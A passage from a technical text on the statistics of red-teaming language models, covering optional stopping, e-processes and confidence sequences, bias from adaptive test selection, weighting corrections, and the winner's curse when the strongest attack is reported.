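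A stricter threshold only delays the false alarm. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that, as the number of tests n grows, the gap between the observed and expected number of failures, measured in standard deviations, keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln n). That value grows very slowly but eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that no constant significance requirement can work for a test of unlimited length, although a requirement can come arbitrarily close to being constant.

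Some researchers decide whether to collect more data after checking whether their results are significant. Statisticians have criticised this practice since at least 1940, when William Feller noticed it in studies of extrasensory perception, according to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022). The paper also cites a 2012 survey of over 2,000 psychologists, of whom 56% admitted doing this.

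### Stopping at the first failure

A tester who only wants to show that a target can fail will stop at the first failure. If it comes on test N, the obvious estimate of the failure rate is 1/N, but this is too high on average. The first failure comes on test n with probability p(1 − p)^(n−1), so the expected value of the estimate is

Σ (1/n) · p(1 − p)^(n−1) = −p ln p/(1 − p).

For a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.65%. Most of the excess comes from campaigns that find a failure early. Fewer than one in ten do so within their first ten tests, but these contribute 2.9 of the 4.65 percentage points. The overestimate is proportionally larger for safer targets. At a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is 0.69%, nearly seven times the true rate.

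The biologist J. B. S. Haldane found a correction for counts that stop at the r-th event. *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945) describes the original use, which was counting blood cells under a microscope until a fixed number had appeared. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that the estimate

(r − 1)/(N − 1)

is correct on average. The last test is a failure by design, so it carries no information about how common failures are, and the correction leaves it out of both counts. To check the result, multiply each possible value of the estimate by its probability. The factor (r − 1)/(n − 1) turns the chance that the r-th failure comes on test n into p times the chance that the (r − 1)-th comes on test n − 1. The latter chances add up to 1, which leaves p.

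If the tenth failure comes on test 800, the corrected estimate is 9/799, or 1.13%, instead of 1.25%. Haldane's approximate formula for the variance, r(N − r)/(N²(N − 1)), gives a standard error of 0.39 percentage points.

The correction needs at least two failures, because with r = 1 it gives zero for every N above 1. The only unbiased estimate from a first failure is 100% if it comes on the first test and 0% otherwise, which is useless for any single campaign. An interval is more sensible. If the first failure comes on test 100, the 95% interval runs from 0.025% to 3.7%, so the upper end is almost 150 times the lower.

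### Stopping after a clean run

Suppose a tester plans to stop at the first failure or after 100 tests, whichever comes first. A target with a failure rate of 1% passes all 100 tests 37% of the time, and the tester then records a rate of zero. Otherwise the tester records a rate of 1/N, where N is the number of tests run. That rate is above 1% unless the first failure comes on the hundredth test, which has a 0.4% chance and is the only case where the recorded rate is right.

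The upper bound of 2.95% for 100 clean tests remains valid under this rule if the tester makes only one attempt. Suppose instead that up to three teams test the same target in turn, each planning 100 tests, and the developer reports the first clean run. A target with a true failure rate of 3% passes a single run of 100 tests 4.8% of the time, but passes at least one of three runs 13.6% of the time. A reader who sees only the clean run would calculate the same bound in both cases.

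### Evidence as a bettor's capital

Ramdas and colleagues describe a way to measure evidence that doesn't depend on the stopping rule. In their method, a bettor who doubts a hypothesis starts with one unit of money. Before each test, the bettor stakes all the money they have on a bet that pays one amount for a safe response and another for a failure. The payoffs can't be negative, and if the hypothesis is true, the average payoff per unit staked can't exceed 1. No strategy makes money on average against a true hypothesis, so a large profit is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

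The bettor's capital is an *e-process*, a running score of evidence against a hypothesis. By definition, if the hypothesis is true, the expected value of an e-process when testing stops is at most 1, whatever the stopping rule.

Take the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 5%, and let the bettor bet on 1%. Each outcome pays its probability at a rate of 1% divided by its probability at 5%. A safe response therefore multiplies the capital by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. At a true rate of exactly 5%, the average payoff is

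0.95 · (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 · 0.2 = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.

At higher failure rates the low payoff comes more often, so the average payoff is below 1. After s safe responses and f failures, the capital is (0.99/0.95)^s · 0.2^f. It reaches 20 after 73 safe responses with no failures, or after 112 safe responses and one failure. Each failure cancels the gains from about 39 safe responses.

### Ville's inequality

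Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, so the threshold of 20 limits the false-alarm rate to 5%.

For the proof, suppose the bettor quits as soon as the capital reaches 20, or after n tests if it hasn't. Quitting only means placing no more bets, so the average final capital is still at most 1. Let q be the chance that the capital reaches 20 within n tests. In those cases the bettor ends with at least 20, and in all others with at least zero. The average is therefore at least 20q, so 20q ≤ 1 and q ≤ 5%. This holds for every n, so it also holds for a campaign with no limit. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) derives a more general result by combining Doob's optional stopping theorem, which bounds the average, with Markov's equality. Ville's inequality is a corollary of that result.

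In the example, the guarantee is almost exact. A safe response adds 4.2% to the capital, so the capital is between 20 and 20.84 when it first reaches the threshold of 20. At a true rate of 5%, the capital either reaches the threshold or eventually shrinks towards zero, so its chance of reaching the threshold is between 1/20.84 and 1/20, or 4.8% and 5%. That is the total chance over an unlimited campaign, whereas the fixed-size test applied after every result had already let through 12.6% of such targets by the 208th test.

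A tester can therefore stop for any reason, including a sudden loss of access. If access ends after 40 clean tests, the tester can report the capital of 5.2 as moderate evidence. A rejection also stands if the campaign continues, because the 5% limit covers the capital's whole history, including its highest point. For example, a failure immediately after 73 clean tests would reduce the capital from 20.3 to 4.1 without undoing the rejection. Reporting the final capital as well shows readers that the later evidence was less favourable.

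### Choosing the bet

The table gives the total number of tests needed to reject "at least 5%", depending on how many failures occur. The fixed-size column is valid only if the tester chose that number of tests in advance.

| Failures | Fixed size | Bet on 1% | Bet on 0% | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 | 59 | 64 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 | never | 130 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 | never | 170 |

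Betting on 0% multiplies the capital by 1/0.95 for each safe response, so it reaches 20 after 59 safe responses in a row, as quickly as the fixed-size test. But a single failure reduces the capital to zero for good. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it. A bettor who splits the money evenly between 0% and 1% at the start does nearly as well when every response is safe, and can still recover from a failure.

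*Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021) gives a general formula that covers both bets. If the result X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe response, the payoff against "at least μ" is

1 − c + c · (1 − X)/(1 − μ),

where c is the share of the capital at risk. With μ = 5%, a stake of 0.8 gives the bet on 1%, and a stake of 1 gives the bet on 0%.

The 14 extra clean tests let the tester continue after a failure. A target with a true failure rate of 1% passes a fixed-size test of 59 only 55% of the time, and if it fails, the tester has no valid way to continue. With the bet on 1%, the same target always passes eventually, after about 122 tests on average.

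But the bet on 1% can do badly at other rates. If the true rate is 3%, the hypothesis is false, yet failures are frequent enough that the capital shrinks in the long run. The break-even rate is about 2.5%. Ramdas and colleagues describe two remedies. The bettor can spread the money over many possible rates from the start, or re-estimate the rate after each result and use the estimate for the next bet. Both are valid because the bettor commits to each bet before seeing its outcome.

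### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed during the Second World War, uses the same ratio of probabilities. According to *Sequential Analysis*, the US National Defense Research Committee thought the method useful enough to keep from the enemy, so Wald first reported it in a restricted document in 1943.

Wald's test can distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%, with error rates of about 5% in each direction. After each test, the tester divides the likelihood of the results so far at a 1% failure rate by their likelihood at 5%. The tester stops and concludes that the rate is 1% if this ratio rises to 19, or that it is 5% if the ratio falls to 1/19. A target therefore passes after 72 tests with no failures, and is rejected if it fails twice in the first eight tests.

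Ramdas and colleagues point out that Wald's tester must specify the stopping rule beforehand, while the e-process leaves it open. A bettor who sees two early failures can therefore continue and may still recover. But Wald's test has a lower boundary at which the tester gives up on proving a target safe. The e-process has no such boundary, so a campaign against a mediocre target could go on indefinitely without a verdict.

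### Confidence sequences

To bound the failure rate, the tester imagines one bettor for each candidate rate and discards a candidate once its bettor's capital reaches 20. The candidates that remain after each test form an interval, and the series of these intervals is called a *confidence sequence*. The true rate is one of the candidates, and by Ville's inequality its bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) notes that most, if not all, methods for building such sequences rely on this inequality.

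Suppose each bettor bets that the true failure rate is a fifth of the candidate rate, as in the bet on 1% against 5%. After 300 clean tests, the bets give an upper bound of 1.24%, compared with 0.99% for a campaign of fixed size. If three of the 300 tests fail, the bound is 3.2%, compared with 2.6%. The tester can report the bound from the bets at any point, and can keep testing if it is too high.

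If the target fails 1% of the time, the upper bound in this simple version settles near 2.0% and never gets closer to the true rate, because the bettors keep staking 80% of their capital on rates that are far too low. *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (2026) states the goal as excluding every false candidate rate as early as possible, which requires stakes that adapt to the results. For a two-sided interval, each bettor also splits its capital between betting that failures are rarer than the candidate rate and betting that they are more common.

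### Designs from clinical trials

Clinical trials usually handle repeated looks at the data with a *group-sequential design*, in which researchers plan several looks and make the threshold at each one strict enough to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Stuart Pocock's design uses the same threshold every time, which *Sequential Analysis* gives as 2.94% for two looks and 2.21% for three. McPherson calculated 1.07% for ten looks. The O'Brien–Fleming design starts with very strict thresholds and ends with one close to the usual 5%.

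These designs are efficient when the researchers know the maximum size. A two-look Pocock trial with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect has a maximum size 10% larger than a single-look trial's. But if the effect exists, the trial often stops at the first look, so its average size is 22% smaller than the single-look trial's.

Both designs require the researchers to fix the number of looks and the sample size at each. Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this requirement in 1983 with *alpha spending*, in which the researchers decide beforehand how much of the 5% they may use by each stage of the trial. They can then add or move looks, as long as the results don't influence the timing.

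Alpha spending still fits an open-ended campaign badly. It measures progress as a fraction of the planned total, and a tester who has run 100 tests may be a third of the way through or a tenth. If the 5% error allowance is divided evenly over the campaign, the first look would get 1.7% if it came a third of the way through and 0.5% if it came a tenth of the way through. Red teams also tend to look again or extend the work because of an alarming response, which breaks the condition that the timing of looks must not depend on the results. Once a trial has used its full 5%, it has none left for further tests.

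The tester could give each new look half of the remaining allowance, so that the thresholds are 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. Their sum never exceeds 5%, and the tester doesn't need to set a maximum number of looks. But the tenth look would have a threshold of about 0.005%, and the results still mustn't affect the timing of the looks. An e-process avoids both problems.

### What a spread-out order can break

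The bettor's guarantee requires each bet to be fair, given everything that came before. If the hypothesis "at least 5%" is true, the next test must have at least a 5% chance of failing, whatever the earlier prompts and responses were. Random draws from the reference population satisfy this, but a spread-out list may not.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 prompts contains 100 near-copies of one attack that always works and 900 varied, harmless prompts, so its failure rate is 10%. Farthest-first ordering takes one of the copies early and leaves the other 99 until the end, because they are almost identical to a prompt already on the list. The bet on 1% then reaches 20 by the 113th test at the latest, so the tester always rejects the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 5%, even though it is true.

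A fixed rotation through topics can go wrong in the same way. Suppose there are 100 equally common topics, and the ten on which the target always fails come last in the round. The capital passes 20 on the 73rd test, and the ten failures then reduce it to almost nothing.

Drawing prompts at random within each topic makes valid bets possible again. The simplest approach uses a separate bettor for each topic. A random prompt from a topic fails at that topic's rate, so these bets are fair whatever order the topics come in. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) proves that they remain fair even if the tester uses earlier results to choose the next topic, provided that the tester chooses it before seeing the response.

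For the overall rate, the tester can use one bettor with a constant stake and read the capital only at the end of each complete round. If the topics' failure rates average at least 5%, their expected payoffs average at most 1. Since the draws are independent, the expected payoff for a round is the product of the topics' expected payoffs. That product is at most 1 because its factors are non-negative and average at most 1, so each complete round is a fair bet even though some of the tests within it are not. This assumes the tester draws with replacement or from a very large population.

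Correlation within families of similar prompts can also make bets unfair, and Hait notes that this requires separate methods. One option is to draw whole families at random and place a single bet on each. The payoff formula above works for any X between 0 and 1, so X can be the share of a family's prompts that fail. A family of 25 prompts with no failures then counts as one safe response, and rejecting "at least 5%" takes 73 such families, or 1,825 tests.

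### Pooled and stratified designs

A tester who wants a separate guarantee for every topic may need far more tests than one who wants only an overall result. Hait measured the difference by replaying two language models' recorded answers to exam questions in 57 subjects to find which model was better overall. The pooled design drew subjects at random in proportion to their weights and used a single confidence sequence for the overall difference between the models. The stratified design used a separate confidence sequence for each subject, all valid at the same time, and combined them.

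The pooled design needed a median of 305 comparisons. The best stratified designs needed between 23,985 and 30,385, depending on how Hait weighted the subjects. Each of the 57 separate sequences gets only a small share of the data and a 57th of the 5% error allowance, and their uncertainties add up. Hait calls the stratified design intentionally conservative for a question only about the overall result, and did not test sharper methods that multiply evidence across subjects. The data are exam answers, so the gap may be very different in a campaign with ten topics and rare safety failures.

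Hait also considered options in between, using three ways of weighting the subjects, such as weighting them equally or doubling the weight of scientific ones. Showing that the same model was better under all three took a median of 285 comparisons, and separate intervals for all three took 445. The pooled design with a single weighting took about 200 when Hait tested in only one direction and checked the results more often.

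In the 5% example, the tester needs 73 clean tests to show that the overall rate is below 5%. With ten topics, showing that *every* topic is below 5% takes 73 clean tests in each, or 730 in total. The threshold for each topic can stay at 20, because the tester can make this claim falsely only by wrongly clearing a topic whose rate is really 5% or more, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But an open-ended campaign may end when only some topics have passed. To name those topics with at most a 5% chance of any error among them, the tester has to raise the threshold from 20 to 200, and each topic then needs 129 clean tests.

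### The dispute over Bayesian methods

Bayesian statisticians start with prior probabilities for the possible failure rates and update them as results come in. Many of them argue that the stopping rule is irrelevant. Suppose a campaign ends on test 100 with its third failure. For each possible failure rate p, the probability of these results is proportional to p³(1 − p)^97, whether the tester planned to run 100 tests or to stop at the third failure. The updated probabilities are therefore the same. By contrast, the usual unbiased estimate is 3% under the first plan, while Haldane's is 2/99, or 2.02%, under the second.

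The opposing view judges a method by how often it leads to errors. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, Anscombe (1963) attributes this view to Peter Armitage, who treated controlling error probabilities as a primary requirement for medical trials.

In 2014, the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder used simulations to support the Bayesian position. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes and extends them. Half of 40,000 simulated experiments had no effect, and the other half had an effect whose size was drawn from the prior. Each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or until it had 25 observations. The odds remained accurate. For example, among experiments that ended with odds of 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, those without an effect were about 3.5 times as common as those with one.

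De Heide and Grünwald accept this result but question how far it applies. The odds are accurate on average over effects drawn from the prior, and that average is what matters if the prior represents the researcher's beliefs. But most researchers use default priors chosen for convenience. De Heide and Grünwald show that with most of these priors, the odds can be misleading for particular true values of the effect when stopping depends on the results. Some default priors have infinite total probability, so nobody can draw effects from them or carry out Rouder's check.

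The same problem arises in red teaming. Suppose a tester gives equal prior odds to "below 5%" and "at least 5%", and spreads the probability evenly over each range. After only 14 clean tests, the odds are 22 to 1 in favour of "below 5%", yet a target that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 49% chance of passing all 14. The odds are this high because the tester has assumed that most targets above the 5% limit are far above it, with failure rates such as 30% or 70%, and 14 clean tests are enough to rule those out. A tester who believes this can reasonably accept those odds, but a regulator who expects developers to submit targets close to the limit has no reason to.

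The two approaches agree when the hypothesis is a single value, such as exactly 5%. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the Bayes factor, the number by which the results multiply the prior odds, is then an e-process. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 in favour of the alternative is therefore at most 5%. When the hypothesis covers a range of rates, the Bayesian averages over them, whereas an e-process must be fair at every one, including the borderline rates. This is why the bet on 1% needs 73 clean tests and the evenly spread prior only 14.

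## The mathematics of letting results choose the next test

After a model responds badly to a question about medicines, most testers ask more questions about medicines, and some automated systems follow a similar rule. Choosing the next test based on earlier results is called *adaptive selection*. It usually finds more failures for the same number of tests, but it distorts the recorded failure rate in two ways: the mix of tests drifts away from the population of interest, and the recorded rate within each category becomes biased.

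### A changed mix of tests

Suppose a target fails on 1% of requests in one category and on 30% in another, and the two categories are equally common. The overall failure rate is 15.5%. A campaign that sends 90% of its tests to the worse category will record about

0.1 · 1% + 0.9 · 30% = 27.1%,

and running it for longer won't bring the figure down.

A tester who knows how common each category is can correct this by calculating each category's failure rate separately and averaging the two with equal weights, which again gives 15.5%. The uneven split can even make the estimate more precise. If the tester fixed the split in advance, the reweighted estimate from 1,000 tests has a standard error of 0.91 percentage points, compared with 1.14 for random draws. Results vary more in the worse category, so extra tests are more useful there. The best split, which statisticians call Neyman allocation,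 gives each category tests in proportion to its share of the population times the standard deviation of its results. Here, the worse category would get 82% of the tests. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) places this idea within the long history of survey-sampling designs.

Reweighting can only correct for categories the tester has defined. When Perez and colleagues trained a model to provoke offence, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A tester who sorted those questions by topic could restore the balance between topics, but the "invisible" questions would still be far too common within each topic.

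### Bias within a category

Reweighting also assumes that the recorded failure rate in each category is right on average, which is no longer true when results decide how many tests a category gets. In the smallest example, there are two categories, A and B, and every test in either has a 50% chance of failing. The tester runs one test in each category, then runs a third in the category whose test failed, tossing a coin to choose if both failed or both passed.

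| First results | Third test goes to | Average recorded rate for A |
|---|---|---|
| A fails, B fails | A or B, by coin toss | 87.5% |
| A fails, B passes | A | 75% |
| A passes, B fails | B | 0% |
| A passes, B passes | A or B, by coin toss | 12.5% |

The four cases are equally likely, so the recorded rates for A and B each average 43.75% instead of 50%. Every test had a 50% chance of failing, so the plain share of failures among the three tests is right on average, and reweighting makes the estimate worse in this example.

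The bias arises because A's first result affects whether A is tested again. If the first test fails, A gets the third test three-quarters of the time, and the new result tends to pull its recorded rate down from 100%. If the first test passes, A gets the third test only a quarter of the time, so a recorded rate of 0% usually stays there. For a category with true failure rate p, the bias is

−½ · p(1 − p) · (a − b),

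where a is the chance that the category gets the third test after failing its first, and b is the chance after passing it. If the category's own results have no influence on its later tests, a equals b and the bias disappears. With ties decided by a coin toss, a − b is always ½. The recorded rate is then an eighth too low when the true rate is 50%, but almost a quarter too low when it is 1%.

Categories that a tester abandons early therefore look safer than they are. Suppose a tester sends ten tests to each category, drops every category with no failures, and sends 90 more to each of the rest. A category with a true failure rate of 10% has a 35% chance of passing its first ten tests, in which case its recorded rate stays at 0%. Averaged over all campaigns, its recorded rate is 6.9%. After ten tests without a failure, the tester can report an upper bound of 25.9% on a dropped category's failure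 rate, but not a rate of zero.

### Sampling, stopping and choosing what to report

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this underestimation is general. Their theorem has two conditions, stated here for a rule that seeks out failures. First, if the rule picks a category, it must also pick it if the same number of tests in that category had produced more failures. Second, when the rule doesn't pick a category, that category's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, after any fixed number of tests, the expected recorded failure rate of every category is at most its true rate. The two are equal only if the category's results don't affect how many tests it gets.

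Many common selection rules meet these conditions. A greedy rule always picks the category with the highest recorded rate. An epsilon-greedy rule does the same most of the time but occasionally picks a category at random. Upper-confidence-bound rules add a bonus for categories with few tests. Nie and colleagues also cover Thompson sampling, where the chance of picking a category equals the current probability that it is the worst. At least one automated red-teaming system uses Thompson sampling.

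In simulations with five sources of normally distributed data, Nie and colleagues found that at least three of the five averages were too low in 59% to 74% of runs, depending on the rule. With two sources and a greedy rule, the bias was still a fifth of a standard deviation after 1,000 rounds. A greedy rule may never return to a source that did badly at the start, so a longer campaign doesn't correct the error.

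Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the title of that work misleading for practitioners, because the theorem covers only a category chosen beforehand and a fixed number of tests. They give a formula that allows for any stopping rule. If a category ends with n tests and a recorded rate of r, both of which depend on chance, then

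bias of r = −Cov(r, n)/E[n].

The formula follows because the expected number of failures, E[r · n], equals the true rate times E[n]. The covariance is E[r · n] − E[r] · E[n], so substituting and rearranging gives the bias.

When failures lead to more tests, r and n tend to rise together, so the bias is negative. Stopping at the first failure has the opposite effect, because the campaigns with the fewest tests have the highest observed rates. In the earlier example, this raised the average estimate to 4.65%, when the true rate was 1%. A tester who leaves each category after its first failure will overestimate the category's failure rate for the same reason.

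Choosing which category to report adds an upward bias. In the example with three tests, each category's recorded rate averages 43.75%, but the higher of the two averages 68.75% and the lower 18.75%. A report on "the worst category" therefore overstates its failure rate, even though the sampling rule on its own understates it. Shin and colleagues proved that the net bias is always upward for lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best of several options. It stops when the number of tests on one option reaches a set multiple of the total on all the others, and reports that option. For most such algorithms, the direction of the net bias is still an open question.

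The simplest correction is to send tests in pairs. The first result in each pair helps to decide what to test next, and the second counts only towards the estimate. The average of the second results is unbiased because they don't influence the selection, but it leaves out half the data. In experiments by Nie and colleagues with 8 to 40 tests, its squared error was 1% to 35% larger than that of the uncorrected averages. With a greedy rule and 1,000 tests, it was 5% to 10% smaller.

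The separate e-processes described in the previous section remain valid even when the average is biased, as long as the tester draws prompts at random within each category.

### Weighting by the probability of selection

Inverse-probability weighting estimates the overall failure rate by giving more weight to tests that the selection rule was unlikely to choose. Survey statisticians have used it since work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. Take a pool of N prompts, and let yᵢ be 1 if prompt i fails and 0 if it passes. Before each test, the tester's rule gives every prompt a probability qᵢ, which may depend on all earlier results. The tester draws a prompt using these probabilities and records

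yᵢ/(N · qᵢ).

Multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding up gives

Σ qᵢ · yᵢ/(N · qᵢ) = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ,

which is the failure rate of the whole pool. The probabilities cancel, so the average of the recorded values is unbiased however strongly the rule favours some prompts.

To use the formula, the tester must know the probability of every prompt drawn, and all the other prompts must also have probabilities above zero. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that if some prompts are excluded, the estimate is too low on average by the number of failures among them divided by N. If a rule can never pick 50 of 1,000 prompts and 40 of those 50 would fail, the estimate is four percentage points too low on average. A greedy rule is an extreme case, because at each step it gives every prompt but one a probability of zero.

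Selection probabilities that are small but not zero cause a different problem. In the example with failure rates of 1% and 30%, suppose the tester draws from the safer category only 0.1% of the time. That category makes up half the population, so each of its tests has a weight of 500. In about 99% of 1,000-test campaigns, the tester finds no failure there and estimates an overall rate of about 15%. In the other 1%, a single failure adds 50 percentage points, raising the estimate to about 65%. The average is still 15.5%, but the variance is about 19 times that of random draws. In a typical campaign the tester sees no sign of the high variance, because the rare failure that would reveal it hasn't occurred.

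Nie and colleagues tried this correction with an epsilon-greedy rule that chose at random 10% of the time. The weighted estimate was unbiased, but its squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the uncorrected averages.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that any deterministic rule can meet the requirement if the tester sometimes ignores the rule. With probability ε the tester draws a prompt uniformly at random, and otherwise follows the rule. Every prompt in a pool of N then has a probability of at least ε/N of being chosen, so no weight can exceed 1/ε. But the prompts that the rule picks get almost no weight, about 0.001 each with ε = 0.1 and a pool of 1,000, while the randomly drawn ones get a weight of 10. The estimate is then nearly the same as the unweighted failure rate among the random tenth of the tests. For the other 90% to contribute more, the rule itself has to be random and spread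 its choices over many prompts.

### Active testing

The weighting above allows the same prompt to come up twice, which wastes tests if the target always responds in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues worked out weights for drawing without repeats. At each step they count the failures already found as known and estimate only the rest. If the new prompt had probability q among those remaining, the step's estimate is

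(failures already found)/N + y/(N · q).

Averaging these estimates gives an unbiased result, but it puts too much weight on the early tests. Their improved version, the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), multiplies the result of the m-th test out of M by

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1]

and averages the products. If every remaining prompt is equally likely, all the weights are 1. They also become 1 when the tester has run the whole pool, since there is nothing left to estimate.

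Suppose the first prompt drawn from a pool of 1,000 was a tenth as likely to be chosen as in a uniform draw. Its weight is 9.1 if the campaign ends after 100 tests, but 1.9 if it ends after 900. Because the weights depend on the number of tests, M, a tester who doesn't know the budget in advance can calculate them only once the campaign ends. The proof that the estimate is unbiased also requires that M not depend on the results, so it covers a campaign that ends because access runs out but not one that ends because of an alarming response.

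In *Active Testing* (2021), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues used these weights to estimate the error of image classifiers. They trained a second model to predict the classifier's error on each image, then drew images with probability proportional to that prediction, with a minimum probability for every image. On the simpler image collections, they needed about a quarter as many labelled images as uniform sampling to estimate the error equally accurately, and on a harder one about half as many. Without the weights, the estimates were clearly too high.

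The saving depends on the second model. When Kossen and colleagues relied on one classifier's own uncertainty instead, the estimate was less accurate than with uniform sampling, because the classifier was confident about many of its mistakes. Predicting where failures will be may be even harder in red teaming, because a model has little to learn from if failures are rare and unlike any seen before.

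### Using predictions for prompts nobody has tested

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use predictions for the untested prompts too. For each of n prompts, a model makes a prediction f, such as 1 for "will fail". The tester then tests the prompt with probability π. The estimate of the failure rate is the average over all n prompts of

f + (y − f) · ξ/π,

where ξ is 1 if the tester ran the prompt and 0 if not. An untested prompt contributes its prediction. A tested prompt also contributes the prediction's error, multiplied by 1/π to stand for similar prompts that the tester skipped. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, but bad predictions increase its variance, which is

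(1/n) · (Var(y) + E[(y − f)² · (1/π − 1)]).

Because of the last factor, a wrong prediction contributes 1 to the average in the second term if π is 0.5, but 99 if π is 0.01. A model that is confidently wrong about a group of prompts is therefore dangerous, because the tester will rarely check them. Zrnic and Candès protect against this by mixing the probabilities derived from the model with uniform ones. When the model is updated during the campaign, they give the uniform part a weight of one half by default.

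The optimal rule tests each prompt with probability proportional to the expected size of the prediction error. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) shows that, in an idealised version of its method with pass/fail results, this probability should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's chance of failing. A prompt that fails half the time is then about five times as likely to be tested as one that fails 1% or 99% of the time. A tester searching for failures would choose the prompt that fails 99% of the time, but testing it is of little use for estimation because the result is nearly certain.

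Wu and colleagues predicted a new model's answers to benchmark questions from the records of older models, and used the answers so far to choose each next question. They matched the precision of uniform sampling with as little as a fifth of the questions. A red team with results from earlier versions of a target could use a similar method if the new version fails on similar prompts. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) develops diagnostics to show when such predictions improve the estimate.

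The intervals in this method are approximate and assume a fixed budget. Wu and colleagues also calculated a simple interval that needs no large-sample approximation. With 1,200 questions and a uniform share of 5%, it was the estimate plus or minus 1.57, which is wider than the full range of possible accuracies, from 0 to 1. It is so wide because a uniform share of 5% allows weights of up to 20, and the calculation has to allow for the worst case at every step. Sharper bounds may be possible, and Zrnic and Candès note that some of their results have versions that hold at every stopping time.

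### A reserved random share

None of these corrections works for a person who improvises, because nobody can say how likely the tester was to write a particular prompt after reading the last response. The tester doesn't choose from a list, and most of the prompts that users might send would never have occurred to them, so those prompts had in effect zero probability. Nobody can work out the probabilities afterwards, because the record contains only what the tester sent. An automated attacker that generates text at random may have a known probability for each prompt, but that probability can be extremely small for much of what real users write.

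The tester can avoid the problem by reserving a share of the tests for random draws from the reference population and using only those to estimate the overall failure rate. If every fifth test is a random draw, they make up about a fifth of the tests whenever the campaign ends. The tester can choose the other tests on any hunch, without knowing how likely each prompt was to be chosen.

A smaller random sample gives a weaker bound. If a campaign of 500 tests has 100 random ones and all of them pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95%, while 500 random tests with no failures would give 0.6%. The tester also has to follow the schedule strictly, sending every random prompt, however dull it looks, and counting its result even if the search has already tried similar prompts. If results from either part of the campaign can end it, the bound has to come from an anytime-valid method.

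The two parts can support each other. In the earlier example of a dialect that makes up 2% of traffic, the directed tests may show that the target fails on dialect requests. The tester can then draw 100 new dialect requests at random and 100 from the rest of the traffic. If 30 dialect requests fail and no others do, the estimated overall failure rate is 0.02 · 30%, or 0.6%. But the upper bound on the failure rate for the other 98% of traffic is still 2.95%, because finding one weakness doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to bound the rate there.

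### The winner's curse

Many campaigns end with a report on the most successful attack. Suppose a tester tries 50 styles of attack, sends 40 tests in each, and reports the highest success rate. If every style has a true success rate of 10%, the highest recorded rate will average about 22%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The top result is partly due to luck, so its rate tends to fall in new tests. For normally distributed results, Shin and colleagues note that the expected maximum of K equally good options grows like √(2 log K) standard errors. If two targets are equally safe, the one that was tested with more styles of attack will therefore tend to show a higher maximum success rate.

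This affects only the estimated failure rate. The claim that the target can fail still holds, because each recorded failure did happen. The direct remedy is to choose the winning attack, then run it on new prompts and report only those results.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate correction for a similar problem in benchmarking. Developers often try many instructions on the same exam questions and report the score of the best one. The correction, called SIREN, begins when the search is over:

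1. Freeze a shortlist of candidate instructions.
2. Take a set of questions that the search never used, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Give each candidate a weight that rises with its score on the scoring half.
4. Apply those weights to the candidates' scores on the held-out half.
5. Repeat the split, ten times in their experiments, and average the results.

To compute an interval, they randomly reweight the questions many times and record how much the final figure changes. The calculation includes each question's effect on both the weights and the held-out scores.

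Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven language models and two ways of searching for instructions. The best candidate's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, while SIREN's figures stayed within 0.2 points of it. With one search method on the law questions, the best candidate's score correctly showed whether the search had improved on the default instruction in 15 of 44 cases, compared with 42 of 44 for SIREN.

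Part of that gap comes from how the reference value is calculated rather than from the winner's curse. The reference value uses the same soft weights as SIREN, and in the main experiments these were nearly equal. A candidate scoring 40% got a weight of only 52.5% against a rival scoring 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and the best candidate's true score may be higher. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes estimation error with a difference in what each method reports. They use soft weights because, in simulations where the candidates were nearly tied, picking a single winner in each split gave 95% intervals that contained the right value only 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for soft weights.

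A red team could apply the same steps to a shortlist of attack styles and a new set of harmful requests. It would need weights that favour the strongest attack much more heavily, because the average of a shortlist is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The guarantee would cover only the shortlisted attacks. To learn how strong an attack another search of the same length would find, the team would have to repeat the whole search and count each complete run as one trial, as Kaur proposes.

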